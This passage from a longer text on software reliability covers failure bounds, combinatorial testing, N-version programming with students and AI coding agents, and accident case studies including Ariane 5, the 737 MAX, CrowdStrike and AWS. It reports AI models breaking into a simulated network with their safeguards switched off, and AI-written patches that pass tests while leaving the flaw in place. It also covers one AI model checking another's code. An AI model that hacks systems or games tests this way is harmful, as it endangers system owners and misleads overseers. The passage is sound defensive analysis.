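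The chance of another year without failure is thus at least 97.4%, compared with 50% for the assessor who started with no idea. The worst-case chance of failure is 7.3% over the next ten years, and it stays below 10% over any period at all. This last bound is possible only because the program may be perfect, and a perfect program achieves joint avoidance for its whole life. A system with an ordinary failure rate, even one failure in a billion hours, will eventually fail if it runs for long enough.

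The result depends heavily on the 90% figure, which the year of testing cannot establish and few people would believe for a large program. Littlewood says that claims of perfection for a complex system will not be believable, and wrote in 2000 that proof was practical only for programs of limited size and complexity. AI-written proofs have since relaxed that limit, but the specification or the trusted base may still be wrong, and the assessor has to estimate the probability of that.

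Littlewood also applies the chance of perfection to a plant where a complex protection system has a simple backup. Suppose tests show that the complex system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and an assessor gives the backup a 1% chance of being imperfect. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the complex system does. If the backup's imperfection is unrelated to the complex system's failures, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This calculation doesn't assume that the two systems *fail* independently, and both starting figures are modest enough to support with evidence.

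### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

Testers can also choose inputs deliberately, to reach as many different situations as possible. To find a sensible way to do this, researchers led by Richard Kuhn at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied reports of real failures and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each one. For example, a brake failure that happens whenever the runway is wet has one condition, while one that happens only when the runway is wet and the second pump is in use has two.

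Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compiled the results in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). The table gives the share of failures that needed at most the stated number of conditions to occur.

| Conditions | Recalled medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
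| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure in these data needed more than six conditions. If that is generally true, testers do not have to try every combination of settings. They can use a *combinatorial* test suite, which includes every combination of any two settings, or any three, and so on up to six. Because each test covers many small combinations at once, the suite can be surprisingly short. Here is one for three settings of a brake:

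| Test | Runway | Anti-skid | Pump in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | On | First |
| 2 | Dry | Off | Second |
| 3 | Wet | On | Second |
| 4 | Wet | Off | First |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. These four of the eight possible tests will therefore trigger any failure that depends on one or two of the settings. They would miss a failure that needs a wet runway, no anti-skid and the second pump together. Larger systems need a much smaller share of the possible tests. A system with 34 on-off switches has 17 billion combinations, but NIST's researchers can cover every combination of settings for any three switches in 33 tests and for any four in 85.

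This is probably the best empirical reason to think that a manageable number of tests can deal with many failure modes at once. But six is the maximum only among failures that people noticed and described in enough detail to analyse. A fault that needs eight conditions would appear very rarely and could easily be missing from the reports. Since the tests do not follow the operational profile, passing them all does not justify the 3/*n* bound.

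The count also leaves out some failures that depend on timing or history. Two signals may cause trouble only if they arrive within a millisecond of each other, and a list of settings doesn't include timing. A counter can overflow after months of continuous running. The invented library in the discussion of fuzz harnesses failed only on a second read, though each read would have been harmless by itself. A test suite that sets the inputs once and checks one result would never find that failure.

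Testers must also choose a few representative values for each input. Suppose the brake program fails only when the pedal reading is exactly 1,804,289,383 and the speed reading is exactly 846,930,886. The fault depends on just two conditions, but each reading has more than four billion possible values, so no practical test suite can include every pair. In ordinary use, this fault would almost certainly never matter. But an attacker who could read the program and control both readings would immediately see which values trigger it and could send them.

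### Faults that years of testing left behind

Until recently, a skilled person had to spend a long time reading code to find inputs that expose such flaws. AI models now do this on a large scale, and they have found flaws that conventional testing missed. An Anthropic model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many programs use to play video. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing*, automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the flaw. Running a line shows only that it works with the data it receives in that run.

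Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 differs from a fuzzer largely in how it searches for bugs. Anthropic says that instead of trying random inputs, the model looks at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody fixed, or works out from the code's logic which input would break it.

A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to CyberScoop, it flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six independent security firms reviewed 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed that over 90% were real and over 62% deserved a high or critical rating. If the reviewed findings are typical, the 6,202 include more than 3,800 high or critical flaws.

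The total of 23,019 needs more caution because Anthropic (2026), on the programme's dashboard, defines "candidates" as everything the model suggested before anyone checked it. In November, Anthropic also lowered the number of reports sent to the projects' maintainers because many were duplicates. Still, thousands of serious flaws had survived in widely used code. Commercial software had them too. In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica story in Techdirt's *bug hunting* archive.

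The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* states that by 22 May 2026 maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched only 97 of the flaws. A cautious engineer also restarts the count of failure-free tests after each patch. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, shows why this caution is reasonable. They asked two AI models from the first half of 2026 to repair six serious vulnerabilities under many different conditions. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing what the program did. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

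Most automated searches look for crashes or misuse of memory, because these are wrong in any program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that apply to every program from rules specific to one, such as "every voter can only vote once". A program that counts a vote twice still produces a total without crashing, so a fuzzer does not detect the error.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about this second problem. An oracle is whatever a tester uses to recognize a wrong result. A *logic bug* breaks one of the program's own rules, often one that its developers never wrote down. The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. This suggests that a model can often infer from the code what a program is supposed to do. It also means that many clean test runs in the past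 put a bound only on crashes and other visible failures, since logic bugs could have occurred during those runs without anyone noticing.

None of this contradicts the 3/*n* bound, because a program may contain hundreds of faults and still fail very rarely if ordinary use hardly ever triggers them. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026), who researches software testing, describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and wondering whether the bugs mattered if billions of people had never run into them. That is a good argument about accidental failures, but it does not work if somebody is looking for the bugs on purpose.

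### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Write *w*(*x*) for the share of real use that consists of input *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the program fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. In ordinary use, the probability of failure is the average

Σ *w*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

and this average is what the 3/*n* bound limits. Attackers do not draw their inputs from *w*. They look for an *x* with *f*(*x*) = 1 and send it, again and again if they like. For an attacker who can find and deliver such an input, the probability of failure is the *maximum* of *f*, which is 1 if the program has even one suitable fault. Making the fault rarer in ordinary use lowers the average and leaves the maximum where it was.

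If the brake program with two 32-bit inputs fails on only one pair of readings, and all pairs are equally common, its failure probability is 1 in 18 billion billion. No feasible test would reveal the fault, but an attacker who knows the pair can cause a failure every time. The maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood describe is a more realistic case. They note that a malicious insider who knew the combination that triggers it could keep the software out of action almost continually.

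One way to try to repair the bound is to test with skilled attackers instead of ordinary inputs. If *n* attempts by these attackers all fail, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is at most 3/*n*, as long as the next attacker is of the same kind. A recent experiment suggests that we may not be able to rely on this condition.

The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test how well AI models can break into computer systems. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A security company helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the models to find.

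The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. The oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin gives the newest model's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. Applying the earlier formula in reverse, 12 successes in a row mean that this model's failure rate on this network is probably below about 22%.

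The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result does not show how often the public version would succeed against a defended company. The models also do not break into everything. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" category.

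Still, the comparison between the models makes it harder to extrapolate from failed attacks. In ordinary use, the mix of inputs often changes slowly enough for last year's record to be a fair guide to next year, but attackers' skill changed within months in 2026. If the institute had tested the Zero Energy network only with GPT-5.6 Sol, every attack would have failed, however many were made, until somebody tried GPT-6 Astra.

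## Experiments on whether independent versions fail together

No practical test can show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, so some engineers have tried to reach that level by combining several ordinary programs. In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, separate teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and a voter outputs the answer most versions give. If two of three brake programs output a pressure of 1,200 and the third outputs 0, the brakes get 1,200.

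The idea of independent failures comes from hardware, where engineers can give each channel its own power supply and enclosure. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that programming errors come from human reasoning, so the case for independence is much weaker for software.

Whether separately written versions of a program fail independently mattered both for proposals about how to develop software and for systems already in use. Avizienis suggested that teams might be able to skip much of the usual testing, and someone even proposed buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Airbus already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg.

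### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program examines radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and produces 241 yes-or-no results. A version failed a test if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

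Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. Each input stood for an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million such events correspond to about 20 years of use.

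Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, based on a calculation from the published failure counts in The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

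Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single version failed about 700 times in the million tests, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed about once.

### The mistakes behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Some of the others were ordinary slips, such as using the wrong point's coordinate in a calculation, which caused one program to fail 1,297 times.

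The shared mistakes were generally more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This would work with exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0° and 0.1° differ by less than two millionths, so a computer with limited precision may treat them as equal. More than one programmer also wrote a faulty test for whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at a chosen point is either 0° or 180°, depending on which point is in the middle, and these programmers checked for only one of the two. This mistake made one of their programs fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

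The same mistake doesn't always cause failures on the same inputs. The programs that compared cosines failed between 71 and 206 times each, but two or more failed together on only eight inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that different mistakes also caused failures on the same inputs, because some unusual inputs make several parts of the calculation difficult. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which versions fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

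### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that a better development process would have given a different result. The process described in *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) includes requirements for diversity, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams. The four saw nothing as rigorous in a class project that each student did alone. They also thought that a six-page specification left little room for diversity and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), teams had removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

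Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Some of their programmers had worked 3,000 miles apart, and the correlated failures involved versions from both universities. The UCLA experiments had also used students, and the 64-page specification in the latest one prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ. Above all, a count of identical faults cannot test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group had not published an analysis of coincident failures.

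Knight and Leveson claimed only that versions did not fail independently on their particular problem, and they were right. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Kelly and colleagues also rejected independence in a NASA experiment with twenty versions from four universities.

The critics had a stronger point about what counts as a failure. Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most versions give the *same* wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is true of reliability, but if a system can stop safely when its versions disagree, only matching errors are dangerous. If the two programs in Gothenburg disagree, the signals turn red, which delays the trains but keeps them apart. The A310's slat and flap control disconnects when its programs disagree, and the crew has backup procedures for landing.

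Later evidence also gives some support to the objection about testing. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), 34 teams of students in Hong Kong wrote programs for the problem NASA had used. About 1,200 acceptance tests exposed many shared faults, one of which appeared in 13 versions. After the teams fixed these faults, 30 of the 34 versions passed all 100,000 further tests.

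The other four versions produced 57 coincident failures, compared with about 63 expected from their individual failure counts if they failed independently. But the pairs differed widely. One pair failed together 25 times when about 8 were expected, and another never failed together when 17 were expected. Four faulty programs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that thorough testing can remove many shared faults before versions go into service.

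### The same specification, given to AI agents

The cost of writing several versions kept N-version programming rare, and AI has removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Each configuration wrote one program from the original specification, and 48 of the programs passed 200 acceptance tests.

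Of these 48, 27 never failed in a million further tests, a much higher share than among the students' programs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

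The AI programs had 3.7 times as many coincident failures as expected if they failed independently (429 against 115), while the students' programs had about ten times as many. This difference is not good evidence that AI programs fail more independently than human ones, because one AI program failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 together, and this inflates the expected number. Without that program, the expected number is about 31, and the observed number is still 429, or about 14 times as many.

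Nearly all the coincident failures come from one mistake. Judging from the published figures, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes *through* all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A faulty program would therefore wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

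Ron and colleagues trace many of the coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake came from a hard part, since the question was clear but the programs solved a different problem. The researchers found ambiguity in two other conditions, where two ways of comparing angles should be equivalent but give different results under the specification's rounding rule. Clearer wording could prevent the ambiguity, but might not prevent a mistake in geometry. Ambiguity in the specification mattered more in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a study of twenty programs, where it caused the only two shared faults that were difficult to detect.

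### How much the voting added

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a voting group, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of that success comes from the 27 programs that never failed. A group containing two of them cannot fail, because they outvote the third program whenever it is wrong.

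| Failure-free programs in the group | Number of groups | Groups that never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2,925 | 2,925 |
| Two | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| One or none | 7,000 | 1,548 |
| Total | 17,296 | 11,844 |

In the first row, there were no faults for voting to correct. In the second, voting masked one program's faults, and would have done so even if all the faulty programs had made identical mistakes. Differences between faulty programs mattered only in the third row, where they kept 1,548 of the 7,000 groups (22%) from failing.

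Much of the fall in average failures is also due to the program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average would be about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a group of three, a reduction of less than a third. If the programs had failed independently, a group would have averaged about 0.3 failures, even with the worst program included. The groups did much worse because any two of the 18 programs with the circle mistake outvote a correct third.

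Still, 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, so someone who picks at random is better off with a group. Choosing a better agent would have helped more, since none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, although nobody could have known this before the tests.

### A wider range of problems

A single specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI-written code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then checked how often pairs of the remaining programs failed the same tests. For example, if two programs each fail 3 tests out of 10, they should share 0.9 failures on average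 by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. For extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows, the figure was 72%.

This calculation treats all tests as equally difficult, so a few hard tests could explain part of the excess. The reason doesn't matter for a voting system, because if two of three programs are wrong, the vote can't select the third's correct answer.

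The researchers measured reliability as the share of programs, or voting groups, that passed every test for a problem. Voting raised reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five, less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped most. Groups of three programs by the same model achieved 27% of the possible improvement, and groups using at least two models achieved 44%. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt made little difference.

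As in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, choosing one good model worked at least as well as voting. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself, and no combination of models did better.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs with the same mistake could fail different tests. For one problem, 34 faulty programs produced 16 different patterns of failed tests. The problem depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but most of these programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions. Different test results are therefore weak evidence that programs have different faults.

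The study did not include the largest models available. Its stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than its weaker ones, so its averages may not apply to the best current systems.

### From a thousand lines to a million

The students' programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, while a large real-time system may have millions. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that many faults in large systems lie in the connections between components, which their experiment didn't cover. They argued that a company would probably duplicate only its most critical functions, which can be small. The experiment is therefore relevant to such functions, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the system around them.

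The rates also depend on the test inputs. A program with the circle mistake fails only when the given radius is between the radius of the smallest circle containing the three points and the radius of the circle through all three. Radar data with more such cases would produce more than 419 shared failures from the same code. By the 3/*n* rule, a program that passed all million tests may still fail on up to three in a million inputs.

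The ratios in these experiments therefore cannot be used as a standard correction for other systems. Using different teams, languages or AI vendors may make failures more independent, but engineers still have to measure how often the actual versions or safeguards fail together.

### Measuring an AI writer and its checker

The same question arises when one AI model writes code and another checks it. Ghanem expresses the comparison between the writer's own flaws and flaws planted by someone else as a *coincident-failure ratio*:

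ρ = P(flaw gets past both) / [P(writer makes a flaw) × P(checker misses a planted flaw)]

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A ratio above 1 means the checker is worse at catching the writer's flaws than planted ones, and a ratio below 1 means it is better.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 100 of them contain a flaw. A second model checks the programs and misses 30 of the flawed ones, so 3% of all the programs have a flaw that escapes detection. The checker also examines 100 programs with planted flaws and misses 10. If the two models failed independently, the rate of escaped flaws would be 10% × 10%, or 1%. The ratio of the observed rate to the rate expected under independence is therefore 3.

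Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each kind of flaw, because an overall figure can hide where the problem lies. The invented results might break down like this:

| Kind of flaw | Writer's flaws missed | Planted flaws missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 1.0 |
| Missing permission checks | 27 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 3.9 |
| All | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 3.0 |

Here the checker adds independent protection against memory errors, but it misses most of the writer's mistakes about permissions. The engineers could have a different model, a conventional analysis tool or a person check permissions instead, and measure again. They should also include programs without flaws in the test, because a checker that rejects every program would catch every flaw but be useless.

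The ratio is hard to measure because someone has to find the writer's flaws without relying on the checker. Otherwise, the count will leave out flaws that both models overlook. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which would push the ratio above 1 even if the two models shared no special blind spot. Running an unrelated checker on both sets would help reveal this, since it would also miss a larger share of the natural flaws.

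Ghanem has not yet measured the ratio for any pair of models. Anyone who does will need to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes and keep the test flaws secret so that nobody can tune a model to pass.

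## What accidents, outages and operating records show

Unlike experiments, which count failures under conditions that researchers choose, accident reports describe combinations of events that got past every safeguard in a real system. Four cases are documented well enough to show which safeguards existed, what defeated them, and whether any part broke its specification. In the last two, mechanisms meant to protect a system or keep it running caused the trouble.

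### A rocket whose backup failed first

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. They had identical hardware and software, and the software was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a function that aligned the rocket's inertial reference units before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

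The alignment function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large 36.7 seconds into the sequence, ten seconds before the function would have switched itself off. The backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same software and measured the same movements, shut down about a twentieth of a second later. It sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

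Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload limit of 80% and because these values seemed either physically limited or far below the danger level. Horizontal velocity, one of the three, stayed below that level on Ariane 4 but exceeded it on Ariane 5.

The supplier of the units had followed the specification, which required the processor to stop after any such error. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. Stopping makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults, because the backup is then probably still working. Here the rule shut down two computers whose hardware was working. A formal proof that the number always fits into 16 bits would have had to assume a limit on horizontal velocity, and a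 proof that assumed Ariane 4's limit would have been valid but would not have covered Ariane 5's flight.

Ordinary testing could have prevented the accident. The project team had planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations, but decided in 1992 to use a software model of them instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. When investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory, it failed in the same way. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board also noted that reviews in a programme of this size resolve thousands of problems.

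### One sensor and many alarms

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft already meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. If a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

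On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and by the end the pilots were no longer fully countering it. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the two sensors differed by 59 degrees. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The main safeguard was the crew, who could reverse each movement with switches on the control wheel or disconnect the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but the aircraft was already out of balance, and the flight data suggest that somebody later switched the motor back on.

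Before certification, Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer the way MCAS would. The tests did not include a faulty sensor, which would also have made the control column shake and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect the pilots' response. The sensor fault was therefore a common cause, because it created the hazard and weakened the pilots' response, which was the safeguard against it.

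Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have brought in the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with a design that relies on one sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a 2012 Boeing email in which an engineer asked colleagues whether to use the higher rating, since some pilots might not recognise the problem in time. One test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing gave the FAA the simulator result.

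All MAX aircraft were supposed to have another safeguard, an alert that appears when the two sensors disagree. The software supplier had tied it to an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert, and most airlines did not know. Boeing discovered the problem in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

Unlike the Ariane units, parts of this aircraft violated their requirements. The sensors gave false readings, and an alert included in the approved design was missing. MCAS responded to its input as Boeing had programmed it to, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that Boeing also required it not to interfere with the pilots' control of the aircraft or with recovery from a dive. MCAS interfered with both. So the same software could satisfy its detailed design and violate the requirements the design was supposed to meet.

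Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). They said that removing any one factor would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

The most important finding on avoiding many failure modes at once comes from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions and NASA. The panel examined the rule that lets a manufacturer recertify only the changed parts of an existing aircraft and the areas those changes affect. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects or with how the changed systems interacted with each other and with the crew. The panel warned that as systems grow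 more complex, an aircraft can comply with every applicable regulation and still be unsafe.

### A security update that crashed computers

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, where it can see and block more than an ordinary program can, but a single bad memory access there can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, an update crashed about 8.5 million computers this way, by Microsoft's estimate.

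The update contained only new patterns for recognising attacks, with no program code. A definitions file listed 21 inputs for patterns of this type, but the program supplied 20. The mismatch had been harmless since February because every earlier pattern accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the new patterns required a specific value, so the program tried to check the 21st input, read past the end of its list and crashed.

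CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) makes it possible to follow the mismatch past each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|
| Automated tests with 12 fixed cases | All of them accepted anything in the 21st field |
| Stress test | The test pattern matched any value |
| Automatic check of each update | It used the definition with 21 inputs |
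| Several earlier updates in real use | They also accepted anything in the 21st field |
| Check for reading past the end of the list | Missing |
| Release to a few customers first | Not done for this kind of update |

Most of these safeguards missed the same case, a specific value in the 21st field, so passing all of them gave hardly more assurance than passing one. In the terms of the NIST studies, the failure needed only that one condition, and a test suite that gave each field a specific value just once would have exposed it. The months of use without a crash could not support a 3/*n* bound, because the input that caused the crash never occurred in them.

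Two ordinary errors explain this case. The program did not match its definitions file, and it lacked a standard check. CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, added the missing check and written tests for every field. It also now releases such updates in stages and watches the results before each wider release. Staged releases, like the ship's lifeboats, limit the damage whatever the cause.

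Hurried updates were again a suspected cause when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the FAA and the US National Security Agency in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and that the US government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by an attack. The director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws.

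### A repair system that deleted the address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. On 19 and 20 October 2025, many of its services in northern Virginia failed for about fourteen and a half hours. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Since these machines change constantly, AWS updates the directory automatically. One program writes plans that list the machines to use, and three others, called Enactors, apply them. The Enactors work independently in separate locations so that losing one location won't stop the updates.

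AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of them interacted:

| Step | First Enactor | Second Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that its plan is newer than the one in use | |
| 2 | Meets unusual delays and keeps retrying | Puts a much newer plan into effect everywhere |
| 3 | Replaces the newer plan with its own, now very old | Starts deleting very old plans |
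| 4 | | Deletes the plan that is now in use |

The deletion left the database's name with no addresses. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so all three copies of the safeguard were useless until engineers repaired the directory by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Judging from AWS's description, each step followed a reasonable rule. The first Enactor had checked the age of its plan, and the clean-up deleted only plans that were many generations old. But the system did not protect an invariant that spans both steps, that no process deletes the plan in use. Testing either Enactor by itself would not have revealed this.

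The directory fault accounts for less than three hours of the outage, and the recovery caused most of the rest. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs a record called a lease on a server before it can start new virtual machines there, and it gradually lost these leases while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew so many leases that they expired before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

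New virtual machines then started faster than another system could connect them to the network. Automatic health checks got no response from some of them and took working equipment out of service. The fluctuating results overloaded the health checks, and the overload triggered another safeguard that removed more capacity. The connection errors ended after engineers switched off the automatic removal.

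AWS's customer support site also had a safeguard, which failed for a different reason. The site was designed to bypass a system that checks customers' accounts if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system instead returned invalid data, a failure mode the safeguard didn't cover, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

### How simple most failures are

Four famous cases cannot show what is typical. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Ding Yuan and colleagues, 2014) covers a broader sample of 198 randomly selected failures. Users had reported them in five widely used systems for storing or processing data on many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis.

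Most of the failures (77%) required a combination of events, such as a machine restarting while a user was writing data. This supports the view that engineers miss combinations. But 90% required no more than three events, and nearly all could be reproduced on three machines or fewer, so testers could find them without replicating a large data centre, although the order of the events usually mattered.

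Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. Ariane 501 fits this pattern because the conversion error occurred in a function that was no longer needed, and the response to it destroyed the rocket.

Yuan and colleagues estimated that simple tests of the error-handling code would have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In about a third of all the catastrophic failures, a reviewer could have spotted the mistake without understanding the system. Some error handlers were empty, and others contained only a programmer's note to finish them later.

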